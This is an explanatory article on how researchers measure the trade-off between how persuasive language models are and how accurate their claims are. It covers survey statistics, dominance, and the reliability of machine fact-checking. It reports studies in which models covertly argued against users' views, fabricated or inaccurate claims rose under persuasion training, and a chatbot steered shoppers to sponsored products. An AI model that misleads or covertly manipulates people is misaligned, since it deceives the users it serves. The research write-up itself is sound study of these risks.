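# Measuring the persuasion–accuracy frontier of language models

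## What a persuasion–accuracy frontier is

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. Researchers can tell a model to change people's minds and then measure two things: how far it moves the attitudes of the people who talk to it, and how many of its factual claims are true. Each version of the model is then one point on a plot of persuasion against accuracy. The persuasion–accuracy frontier is the outer edge of what is possible on that plot, where a model can't be made more persuasive without making it less accurate, or more accurate without making it less persuasive. Economists and engineers call this a Pareto frontier.

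The question took its present form in July 2025, when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues released *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three large experiments with 19 models and reported that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the version that *Science* accepted, they call this a "potential tradeoff". Whether it is an actual tradeoff depends a good deal on what "tradeoff" means.

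### Prompts, experiments and error bars

A prompt is the written instruction that a model receives before it replies, such as an instruction to argue for a given policy as persuasively as it can. Post-training is any training or adaptation after the model's initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate chosen example dialogues. In reward-model selection, they leave the model unchanged, have it write several replies at each turn, and send the one that a second model predicts will be most persuasive. A condition is one tested combination of model, prompt and post-training.

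Researchers measure how a condition affects attitudes with a randomized survey experiment. They randomly assign participants either to talk to the model or to join a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Everyone rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference to whatever they varied, as *Surveys in clinical research* explains for survey experiments in general. The persuasion effect is the mean attitude after the conversation minus the control group's mean, in percentage points (pp) of the scale. If the people who talked to the model end at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 pp. Claim accuracy is either the share of the model's checkable claims that a fact-checker rates as more true than false, or the mean of the fact-checker's ratings from 0 to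 100.

Another sample of participants would give slightly different numbers. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a difference between two group means, it is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the standard deviation of attitudes within a group and n is the number of people in it. With a made-up standard deviation of 25 points and 1,000 people per group, the standard error is about 1.1 pp. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

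A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here an effect of 8 pp would have an interval from 5.8 to 10.2. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, explain that if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. This doesn't mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 5.8 and 10.2, a reading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists among the common mistakes. A Bayesian interval can be read that way, but it requires added assumptions about how large effects are likely to be. Hackenburg and colleagues report Bayesian intervals for some of their results.

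### Dominance, with five invented points

Write P(a) for the persuasion effect of condition a, and A(a) for its claim accuracy. Condition a dominates condition b if

P(a) ≥ P(b) and A(a) ≥ A(b), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

*Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn, 2025) gives the same definition for quantities to be minimized, so its inequalities point the other way. For many pairs, neither condition dominates because one persuades more and the other is more accurate. The definition doesn't require deciding how much accuracy a point of persuasion is worth, so people who disagree about that can still agree on which conditions dominate which. It treats more persuasion as better, as a health campaign might. A regulator who worries about persuasive machines would not, but can use the same plot to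 see how much persuasion is possible for someone who insists on accurate claims.

Here are five conditions. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Persuasion effect (pp) | Claim accuracy (share of claims, %) |
|---|---|---|
| V | 4 | 92 |
| W | 6 | 84 |
| X | 10 | 80 |
| Y | 9 | 74 |
| Z | 3 | 88 |

V is the most accurate condition and X the most persuasive, so no other condition dominates either of them. None dominates W either, because X and Y are more persuasive but less accurate, while V and Z are more accurate but less persuasive. X dominates Y, with a persuasive effect of 10 pp against 9 and accuracy of 80% against 74%, and V dominates Z. The observed front is the set of conditions in a study that no other tested condition dominates, which here is V, W and X.

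Accuracy falls from V to W to X because of how the front is defined, so the decline is not an empirical finding. If W were more persuasive than V and at least as accurate, W would dominate V, and V would drop out. Every observed front with more than one distinct point therefore slopes downward, even when persuasion and accuracy are unrelated. Suppose 20 conditions have random, independent scores for persuasion and accuracy, with no ties, and are ranked from most to least persuasive. The condition in place k is on the front only if it is the most accurate of the top k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of conditions on the front is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, and these points will look like a trade-off.

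### Three claims that sound alike

"Persuasion trades off against accuracy" can mean that the two correlate negatively across conditions (the correlation claim), that some particular change raises one and lowers the other (the single-change claim), or that no condition could improve both (the limit claim). Each claim needs different evidence.

The correlation claim is the easiest to check and the weakest. In the invented table, the correlation is −0.86 (−1 would be a perfect falling line), yet anyone using Y can gain on both axes by switching to X. Evolutionary biologists are familiar with this problem from studying trade-offs such as growth against reproduction. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters* describes oaks whose growth and reproduction were negatively correlated because the climate affected both, with no trade-off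 in how the trees used their biomass. On this view, establishing a trade-off requires identifying the constraint that forces the choice.

A positive correlation can be just as misleading. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* describes what biologists call the Y-model, in which organisms differ in how much food they acquire and how they divide it between two uses. The trade-off produces a negative correlation only if organisms differ more in how they divide food than in how much they acquire. Otherwise, those with more food do better on both counts, which hides the trade-off each one faces. Capability plausibly plays the role of food in language models, since a more capable model can both know more and argue better. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. We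 can't infer much from this about whether any one of those models could become more persuasive without becoming less accurate.

The single-change claim is causal, and a randomized experiment can settle it. If two conditions differ only in the prompt and participants are randomly assigned to them, the difference in outcomes is the effect of the prompt. But the result applies only to that change from that starting point. In the table, moving from V to X raises persuasion by 6 pp and lowers accuracy by 12 points, while moving from Y to X lowers neither. Other changes to the same model may also have different effects. In the experiments with 19 models, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy with no detectable loss of persuasion.

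Only the limit claim is about the attainable frontier, the best combinations of persuasion and accuracy that any model, prompt or training could reach, whether or not anyone has tested them. For a particular condition, it means that nothing anyone could build would dominate that condition. One counterexample would refute this, but failed attempts to find one can't prove it, however many there are. The claim is plainly false for a mediocre condition like Z, so the question worth arguing about is whether the most persuasive conditions have to give up accuracy or whether the people who built them just never tried to make them accurate.

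A trade-off that appears after one change in training is not necessarily a limit on what models can achieve. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training models by trial and error, with a reward only for shifting beliefs, substantially increased misaligned behaviour, a category that includes fabrication but is wider than inaccuracy. A combination of explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took alignment into account then improved both alignment and persuasiveness, which shows that the earlier increase in misalignment came from the way the models were trained.

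The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the work on 19 models, has suggested a possible real constraint. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, models that make more and more claims may run out of reliably accurate facts and begin to use weaker material. AISI also warns that the results do not imply that false claims persuade better than true ones. If this explanation is right, the constraint is how many good facts a model can draw on during a conversation, and a model that can draw on more would have a different limit.

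### Observed front and attainable frontier

If measurement were perfect, an observed front could err only by understating the true frontier. For a minimum accuracy t, let P̂(t) be the largest persuasion effect among tested conditions with accuracy of at least t, and let P*(t) be the upper limit over all possible conditions that meet that minimum. The tested conditions are a subset of the possible ones, so P̂(t) ≤ P*(t). Testing more conditions can raise P̂(t) but never lower it. In the invented table, P̂(85) is 4 pp, which comes from V. If someone built a condition with an effect of 7 pp and an accuracy of 90%, P̂(85) would rise to 7 pp.

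Economists have used this estimator for decades, usually to estimate how much a firm could produce from given inputs. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, describe it as the lowest monotone step function that covers all the data points. The estimate approaches the true frontier as more firms are drawn at random, under some conditions on how many of them lie near the edge. These conditions matter because, as *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) points out, if the firms that choose their inputs badly also use them badly, the upper envelope of observed outputs lies strictly below the true frontier nearly everywhere.

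Persuasion studies are further from the ideal than that. Researchers choose the conditions, often to find out what persuades, so they aren't a random sample of everything one could build. Hackenburg and colleagues designed all their added persuasion-training methods to make models more persuasive, and none also rewarded accuracy. A gap in the upper right corner of such a plot, where persuasion and accuracy are both high, may just mean that few people have tried to build models that are both persuasive and accurate.

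The argument for P̂(t) ≤ P*(t) assumes that the plotted points are true values, but survey estimates contain error, so the inequality is no longer guaranteed. Suppose X's true effect is 10 pp and the survey estimates it at 11.5 pp, which is unremarkable with a standard error of 1.1 pp. The observed front now passes through a point that perhaps no model can reach. Such errors do not cancel out, because the front consists of the best-looking points, which are more likely to be overestimates. Daouia and colleagues call the step-function estimator "very non-robust to extremes". A fact-checker that is too lenient would also push points past the attainable frontier, and a larger sample of conversations would not correct this.

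### Mixing two conditions

An operator can mix V and X by choosing between them at random for each new conversation. If V is chosen with probability α, the expected persuasion effect is αP(V) + (1 − α)P(X). The same formula holds for accuracy if accuracy is also an average over conversations. As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line from X to V. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for error and cost when a system chooses at random between two policies for sending questions to a cheap or an expensive model. The proof uses only the linearity of expectations, so it also applies to persuasion and accuracy. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses the same idea in its plots of cost against accuracy, where combinations of two neighbouring agents on the frontier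 also count as points on it.

Mixing two conditions can remove a third from the frontier. Assigning each person to V or X with equal probability gives an average persuasive effect of 7 pp and an average accuracy of 86%. This dominates W, which has 6 pp and 84%, although neither V nor X dominates W alone. The mixture can be used in practice, but its averages don't describe any single conversation, because half of the audience still talks to a model that gets a fifth of its claims wrong.

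Whether mixtures fall on a straight line also depends on how a study averages accuracy. Suppose V makes 5 checkable claims per conversation and X makes 25. If the study pools all the claims and reports the share that are accurate, each conversation with X counts five times as much as one with V, and the fair-coin mixture scores (5 × 92 + 25 × 80)/30 = 82%. That is below W's 84%, so the mixture no longer dominates W, and neither does any other mixture of V and X.

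## Measuring persuasion by attitude change in surveys

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by asking people the same questions before and after a conversation. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and ran their three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025.

### One participant's session

A participant passes a short writing test and reads a consent form saying she may talk to an AI. The software picks a political statement for her at random, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. She answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether she supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers subtract the second answer from 100 and average the result with the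 other two answers. If she answers 40, 70 and 50, her score is (40 + 30 + 50)/3 = 40. She also writes a few sentences explaining her view.

The software then randomly assigns each participant to a condition. Most talk to a model prompted to persuade them of the statement or, if they already agree, to strengthen their agreement, without revealing this goal. They must stay for at least two turns to be paid and can continue for up to ten. The average conversation had seven turns and took nine minutes. Participants in the control group chat with a model about topics such as cats, working from home or iPhones, though in the first experiment a fifth of them read a short non-political text instead. Everyone then answers the same three questions again, and the researchers explain what the study was about.

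If our participant finishes at 52, she has moved 12 points. She might have moved a little without any persuasion, since people who give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second time. The control group shows how large such changes are.

### From answers to a persuasion effect

The researchers estimate all the effects in an experiment with a regression like this one:

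final attitudeᵢ = β₀ + β₁ · initial attitudeᵢ + Σ τ_c · D_ic + εᵢ

Here i is a participant, and D_ic is 1 if participant i was in condition c and 0 otherwise. For the control group, D_ic is 0 for every condition, so τ_c is the persuasion effect of condition c. The last term, εᵢ, is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The regression includes the initial attitude because it strongly predicts the final one. For the second experiment's conversations with Llama models, β₁ was 0.79. Suppose the people who talk to a model happen to start 2 points above the control group. Comparing only final attitudes would overstate the model's effect by about 1.6 points (0.79 × 2), and the regression removes this error. Random assignment makes such chance differences cancel out over many experiments, but any one experiment still has them.

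Adjusting for initial attitudes reduces the standard deviation that determines precision from σ to σ√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between initial and final attitudes. ρ equals the slope when initial and final attitudes have the same standard deviation. With ρ = 0.79, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation to 61% of its raw value and the number of participants needed for a given precision to 38%.

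The published results allow a rough check of the 25-point standard deviation made up for the earlier example. In the third experiment, 5,348 people talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 5,271 to the August 2024 version, and the standard error of the difference was 0.30 pp. That implies a standard deviation of about 15.5 points after adjustment, so 25 points was about right for raw attitudes. In the control group the adjusted figure was only about 10 points, presumably because talking about an unrelated topic such as cats doesn't change most people's views on an issue such as carbon emissions.

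### How many people it takes to tell two conditions apart

For single models, the published standard errors run from about 0.3 to 0.7 pp. They are for the difference between a condition and the control group, so they include the control group's own error. All conditions in an experiment share that control group, so if its average is half a point too low, every condition looks half a point more persuasive, and no condition starts or stops dominating another. To rank two conditions, it's better to compare them directly.

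With n people in each condition, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% level, a study needs

n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

participants per condition. With s = 15.5 and d = 1 pp, that is about 3,800. With 1,850 per condition, the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in two. Without the adjustment for initial attitudes, and with a standard deviation of 25, the study would need about 9,800 per condition.

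Here is what the same formula gives for the group sizes in the British experiments.

| Participants per condition | Where groups of this size occur | Standard error of a difference (pp) | Difference detected 80% of the time (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | One model with one prompt, third experiment | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 670 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, second experiment | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 980 | Grok-3, third experiment | 0.7 | 2.0 |
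| 2,650 | GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, third experiment | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3,800 | Needed to detect 1 pp | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The first row matters most for a frontier because each point on the plot stands for one model with one prompt. At that level, the third experiment would usually miss a difference of 2 pp and would miss one of 3 pp about 30% of the time. Each model used one of eight prompts, chosen at random, so an average over all eight rests on eight times as many people as the result for any one of them. These averages were precise enough to separate models that were fairly close. For example, the newer GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 by 1.26 pp, with a standard error of 0.44.

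### Do participants just say what the researchers want?

Participants may guess that the researchers hope to see them change their minds, and answer accordingly. This is called a demand effect. Comparison with the control group doesn't remove it, because control participants chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats, and get no hint of which answer about carbon emissions the researchers want.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for the problem by repeating five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and randomly telling some of them what the researchers were hoping to find. Telling them this didn't change the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as expected didn't consistently do so. According to the blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a critic named Sood attributes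 this to participants not paying attention. If so, the result is less reassuring for the British experiments, because people who stay for seven turns when two would earn the fee are probably paying attention and may be better at guessing what the researchers want.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed what participants believed about the researchers' aims to see how much this could shift the participants' behaviour. Over 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, from which they infer that typical demand effects are probably modest. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 3 pp, which would be a sizeable part of a 10 pp persuasion effect, although the figure is a bound and comes from quite different tasks. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design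 normally deals with the problem.

Newer chatbot experiments provide more direct evidence on demand effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the most effective prompt from the British experiments on 1,500 participants and found that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. If participants were mainly trying to please the researchers, the disclosure should have made it more persuasive. The experiment doesn't rule out demand effects, since the disclosure may also have put people on their guard. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered shoppers towards sponsored products. A "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products lowered the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored product only slightly, to 55.5%.

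People can also show that they have changed their minds by giving money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to fully explain this result.

Demand effects would matter little for a frontier if they were the same size in every condition, because they would shift all the points equally. But they could be larger in conditions that make the aim to persuade more obvious. That aim is more obvious when a model lists 25 facts in favour of one side than when it asks questions and listens, so some of the measured advantage of listing facts could come from demand effects.

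### Dropout, repeat visits and paid volunteers

Some people leave after being assigned to a condition but before reporting their final attitude. In the British experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% did so, depending on the experiment and the conversation. These rates are low, but they differ between conditions. In the second experiment, 4.9% of people assigned to GPT-4.5 left, compared with 1.5% of the control group. In the first, 10.6% of people assigned to the smallest model left. If the people who leave dislike being argued with, those who remain are easier to persuade, and the measured effect is too large.

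Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses on the assumption that everyone who dropped out had kept their initial attitude. Their main conclusions held; the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 3.50 to 3.36 pp. The order of conditions with similar scores was less stable. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 scored 11.44 pp on its own and 11.50 pp with reward-model selection, but with the missing answers filled in, the scores were 10.98 and 10.75 pp. Neither gap was larger than its error, so neither order means much, but a frontier drawn from the point estimates would differ between the two analyses.

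Some people may leave after the model has put them off the policy, so assuming that those who left didn't change their minds could still overstate its effect. If the 4.9% who left GPT-4.5 had moved 20 points away from the statement, GPT-4.5's effect would be about 1 pp lower than under that assumption (0.049 × 20). A 20-point shift is a pessimistic guess, but 1 pp is about the smallest difference detectable with the largest groups.

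The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. Those who came back had already read that the research was about whether AI can persuade people. Random assignment spreads them evenly across the conditions within an experiment, so they shouldn't bias comparisons between models there. Comparing a model in the first experiment with one in the third is less reliable, because the third may have had more experienced participants. Two conversations with the same person also provide less information than conversations with two different people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who analysed 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, accounted for this by giving each person their own baseline in the statistical model.

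Paid volunteers aren't representative of the public, but Hackenburg and colleagues got essentially the same results when they reweighted their main analyses to match the British population on age, sex and education. They also cite earlier work in which effects among online workers correlated strongly with those in nationally representative samples. This evidence suggests that the ranking of the conditions will probably generalize to other people better than the exact effect sizes.

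A bigger problem, which reweighting can't fix, is that paying people to talk may produce more attitude change than everyday chatbot use would. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some voters, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation as part of a survey, and their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

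A survey experiment measures the effect of a conversation on people who take part in it. This works for comparing conditions if people would be equally willing to talk to the model in each one, but they may not be. A model that packs dozens of facts into a political discussion could be the most persuasive with paid participants and still lose most of its audience if nobody were paid to stay.

### Running out of scale

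Somebody who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by at most 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues for the first conversation partly because public support for them was moderate, which leaves room for attitudes to move in either direction. Starting points still make a large difference. The average persuasion effect was 9.4 percentage points among all participants and 15.2 percentage points among those who initially disagreed with the statement.

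The top of the scale also shrinks the measured differences between persuaders. Suppose one condition would move everyone by 12 points and another by 8 if there were enough room, but half of the participants start at 50 and half at 95. Those who start at 95 can move only 5 points, so the average measured shifts are (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5 and (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, and the difference falls from 4 points to 2. The order of the conditions is the same, but detecting the difference takes about four times as many participants.

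A ceiling effect may have occurred when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. AI led by 8.7 percentage points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and by 3.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly high (the 75th). They suggest that the second group may have had less room to move. Since every condition in an experiment draws on the same mix of starting points, the ceiling mostly shrinks the measured differences between the more persuasive conditions, which may differ more than the plot shows.

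### What remains after a month

Participants answer the final questions right after the conversation. In the first British experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later. The effect of the first conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 pp (36% of the original), and the effect of the second from 9.0 to 3.8 pp (42%). Velez and colleagues found a slower decline in a separate test, in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations after three weeks.

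If the effects of every condition faded by the same proportion, the conditions on a front drawn from immediate effects would keep their order, but the differences between them would shrink. With 40% of the effect remaining, a difference of 1 pp would become 0.4 pp, and a study would need about 24,000 people per condition to detect it (3,800/0.4²), all of whom would have to come back a month later. This estimate is optimistic because the published standard errors were larger at the follow-up.

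Some evidence suggests that effects fade at different rates. The first experiment also included people who read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. Right after the experiment, the effect of conversation was 2.9 pp larger than that of the message. A month later, half of the message's effect remained, and the difference had shrunk to about 0.1 pp. The estimate of this decline is imprecise (2.8 pp, with a standard error of 1.2), but it suggests that conversation's extra persuasion was mostly short-lived.

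That comparison is between two formats, so it doesn't show how different models or prompts would fare. Hackenburg and colleagues report the later effects only for GPT-4o and the static message, and the social media test had just one persuasive condition, so neither study can show whether the conditions on a front would keep their order over time. The effect of an information-heavy prompt might fade faster because people forget the facts, or more slowly because they remember the conclusion. To find out, researchers would have to follow up participants from several conditions on the front, along with their control group.

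### When the model refuses

A model prompted to persuade may decline to argue for the statement or give a balanced overview instead. Researchers can either include every participant assigned to the condition, whatever the model did (an everyone-assigned, or intention-to-treat, analysis), or keep only the conversations in which the model tried to persuade (a compliant-only analysis).

If a model refuses in a share r of its conversations, the everyone-assigned effect is

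P = (1 − r) · P(complies) + r · P(refuses)

A refusal probably changes few minds, so refusals will usually contribute close to zero to a model's average score. If they contribute nothing, a model that moves people by 12 percentage points when it argues and refuses a fifth of the time scores 9.6 points.

The compliant-only figure is higher, but the comparison is no longer fully randomized, because a model's refusals may depend on the topic or on what the participant writes. For example, suppose two models each move people by 14 pp on easy topics and 6 pp on hard ones when they argue, and each kind of topic makes up half of the conversations. The first model never refuses, so its average effect is 10 pp. The second refuses half of the hard topics, so its average effect across everyone assigned to it is 0.5 × 14 + 0.25 × 6 = 8.5 pp. Its compliant-only effect is 8.5/0.75 = 11.3 pp, which is higher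 than the first model's even though the two are equally persuasive when they argue. A compliant-only comparison is fair only if researchers also restrict the other conditions and the control group to similar people and topics.

The average effect on everyone assigned to the treatment is what an operator would get by using the model as it is. Someone worried about users getting around refusals may care more about how persuasive the model is when it does argue. If assignment had no effect on the people who didn't receive the treatment, we can estimate this without dropping anyone by dividing the average effect by the share of people who did receive it. In the study by Velez and colleagues, universal basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot. The average effect on everyone assigned was 0.034 standard deviations. Dividing it by 0.6 gives about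 0.057 for the people who did discuss the topic, still far below the 0.36 from one open conversation.

The persuasion effects in the British experiments are calculated from everyone who gave a final attitude, which is close to analyzing everyone assigned to a condition. Hackenburg and colleagues also made the open models they trained themselves less likely to refuse, by removing examples of refusals from the training conversations.

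The accuracy analysis, unlike the persuasion analysis, leaves out conversations in which the model made no checkable claims. For the Llama models in the second experiment, the main persuasion analysis covers about 19,300 conversations and the accuracy analysis about 14,600. A model's persuasion and accuracy scores therefore describe different sets of conversations. A refusal that contains no claims lowers a model's persuasion score but doesn't change its accuracy score, so a model that often refuses can look like a weak but truthful persuader.

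## Measuring accuracy with human and machine fact-checkers

The models in the British experiments made 466,769 checkable claims. At ten minutes a claim, one full-time fact-checker would need about 40 years to check them all, so Hackenburg and colleagues used language models and hired people to check a small sample. Every accuracy score on the plot therefore depends on how well those models check facts, and on whether they do so equally well in every condition.

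### From a message to a score

GPT-4o first lists the checkable claims in each message from the persuading model. It is instructed to skip anything obvious or widely known and to restate each claim so it makes sense on its own, including the country, the dates and any source the message cites. Another version of GPT-4o with web search then rates each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and adds a short explanation with links. A claim counts as accurate if its rating is above 50.

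Suppose a conversation contains four claims, rated 90, 85, 70 and 40. The three rated above 50 count as accurate, so the share of accurate claims is 75%, while the mean rating is 71. Hackenburg and colleagues score a condition by averaging this share across its conversations, so a conversation with one claim counts as much as one with thirty. They repeated the analysis with mean ratings and came to the same conclusions, though the sizes of the gaps changed. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 was ahead of the newer GPT-4o by 4.8 points on the share of accurate claims and by 2.8 points on the mean rating.

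Mistakes can enter before rating begins. If GPT-4o restates a claim about Danish hospitals as one about British hospitals, it may turn a true claim into a false one. The restated claim also needs to keep any source the original cited. "A 2021 Oxford study found that rent controls reduce homelessness" is false if no such study exists, even if rent controls do reduce homelessness. A model that cites a study for every point can therefore make more errors than one that makes the same points without sources.

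Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used GPT-5-mini to extract claims from conversations about conspiracy theories. It found about 35 per conversation, of which only 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the participant's belief. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a search model from another company, rated the claims, and a claim counted as false only if it scored below 40. A claim rated 45 would count as inaccurate in the British experiments but not as false in this American study, so the two sets of accuracy scores shouldn't be plotted together.

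### What the validation study can tell us

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 198 messages to two professional fact-checkers, who each counted the claims in every message and rated their accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the two fact-checkers' answers for each message. These averages correlated with the machine's answers at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

The two professionals agreed less with each other, at 0.78 for the number of claims and 0.67 for accuracy. The machine's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with one professional's and 0.69 with the other's, so they matched each professional's ratings at least as well as the professionals' ratings matched each other. This is decent evidence that the machine can substitute for a typical professional on messages like these.

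The way the researchers chose the messages probably makes the agreement look better than it would be in ordinary use. They spread the sample evenly over the accuracy scale, from 0 to 100, whereas most real messages score fairly high. An error of 15 points hardly matters when comparing a message rated 10 with one rated 90, but it can easily reverse the order of two messages rated 75 and 85. If the errors have the same typical size all along the scale, the correlation in ordinary use would be

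r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of ordinary ratings divided by the standard deviation in the sample. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. The published standard errors imply about 15 for whole conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o under the information prompt, and single messages probably vary more. With a standard deviation of 20, the correlation falls from 0.84 to 0.73, and with 15 it falls to 0.63. The even spread was still a sensible choice, because a random sample of 198 messages would have contained few false claims and revealed little about how well the machine catches them.

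Anyone drawing a frontier faces a more serious limit because all 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The professionals saw nothing written by GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the newer GPT-4o, which make more claims per conversation and get lower ratings. The published validation results also don't break the errors down by prompt.

Even a perfect correlation with the professionals' ratings wouldn't rule out bias, because the correlation would be the same if the machine rated every message 15 points too low. A constant bias would do little harm to a frontier, just as a demand effect of the same size in every condition would do little harm. But errors that are more common in some conditions than in others could create a false trade-off, and a sample from a single model can't show whether the errors differ between models.

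### How checking errors move a point

Let A be the true share of accurate claims in a condition. Let Se (sensitivity) be the share of true claims that the checker rates as true, and Sp (specificity) the share of false claims that it rates as false. Then

observed accuracy = A·Se + (1 − A)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the true claims that pass, and the second is the false claims that slip through.

In a hypothetical experiment, 80% of the claims in each of two conditions are true. In the first condition, the checker recognizes 95% of the true claims (Se = 0.95) and 80% of the false ones (Sp = 0.80). The observed accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 80%, which is correct because the two kinds of error happen to cancel. The claims in the second condition are more obscure, and the checker recognizes only 80% of the true ones, so the observed accuracy is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68%. The second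 condition looks 12 points less accurate than the first, although its claims are just as accurate. If obscure facts also persuade better, a plot of the two conditions will show a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy that doesn't exist.

In the British experiments, the checker may have marked some true but obscure claims as inaccurate. The information prompt tells the model to concentrate on new information that the participant probably doesn't know and to cite specific studies, which encourages obscure claims. The checker has to give every claim a number, even when it can't find any evidence. If it settles on 50 for a true claim for that reason, the claim counts as inaccurate.

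Errors that are the same in every condition can't do this. For two conditions with the same Se and Sp,

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5 points. The checker's errors would make a real trade-off look smaller, but they could not make one appear where none exists.

For the newer GPT-4o, the observed share of accurate claims was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the others. If Sp is 0.80 throughout and Se is 0.95 for the other prompts, the formula implies that Se would have to fall to 0.74 under the information prompt for the checker alone to explain the drop. The checker would then be rejecting about a quarter of all true claims. That would be poor for a checker with web search, though nobody has measured Se for these claims. A smaller fall in Se could explain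 part of the drop.

### Obscure claims, recent claims and related models

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 compare machine fact-checkers with people. Some cover errors similar to the ones that matter here, though none repeats the British task exactly.

The most relevant evidence on obscure claims comes from *LLMpedia* (2026), which turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia and uses a machine judge to label claims as supported, refuted or having insufficient evidence. In one audit, a human expert reviewed 99 claims, 33 from each of the judge's categories, along with the evidence the judge had used. The expert called 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. The judge had therefore called too many claims refuted, and the typical disagreement was about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just failed to mention it. This mistake would lower Se for obscure claims.

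*LLMpedia* argues that such disagreements largely cancel out in the totals, and the number of supported claims changed by only four. But those totals come from one mix of claims, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel in the same way in a condition with many more claims that the web barely mentions. The British scale also has no "insufficient" category, so it forces those claims to one side or the other.

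Recent events could cause similar trouble, because a model's training data stops at some date. *CANDY* (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 78 on questions about Chinese misinformation from before its cut-off date and 71 on later ones. With only 70 questions in each group, this gap is about one standard error, so it's weak evidence of a decline. Web search should also help the British checker with recent claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found larger weaknesses in machine fact-checking for factual statements and for underrepresented languages. The British claims are all in English, but the pipeline extracts only factual statements.

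*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compared its system with the best published fact-checkers on 29,320 claims. The leading systems had a balanced accuracy, the average of Se and Sp, of about 79.5%. If Se and Sp were both 0.795, a true difference of 10 points between two conditions would appear as about 6. The figure doesn't carry over directly, because these systems only had to decide whether a given document supports a sentence, while the British checker had to find its own evidence. But it suggests that the error rates in the hypothetical case are not too pessimistic.

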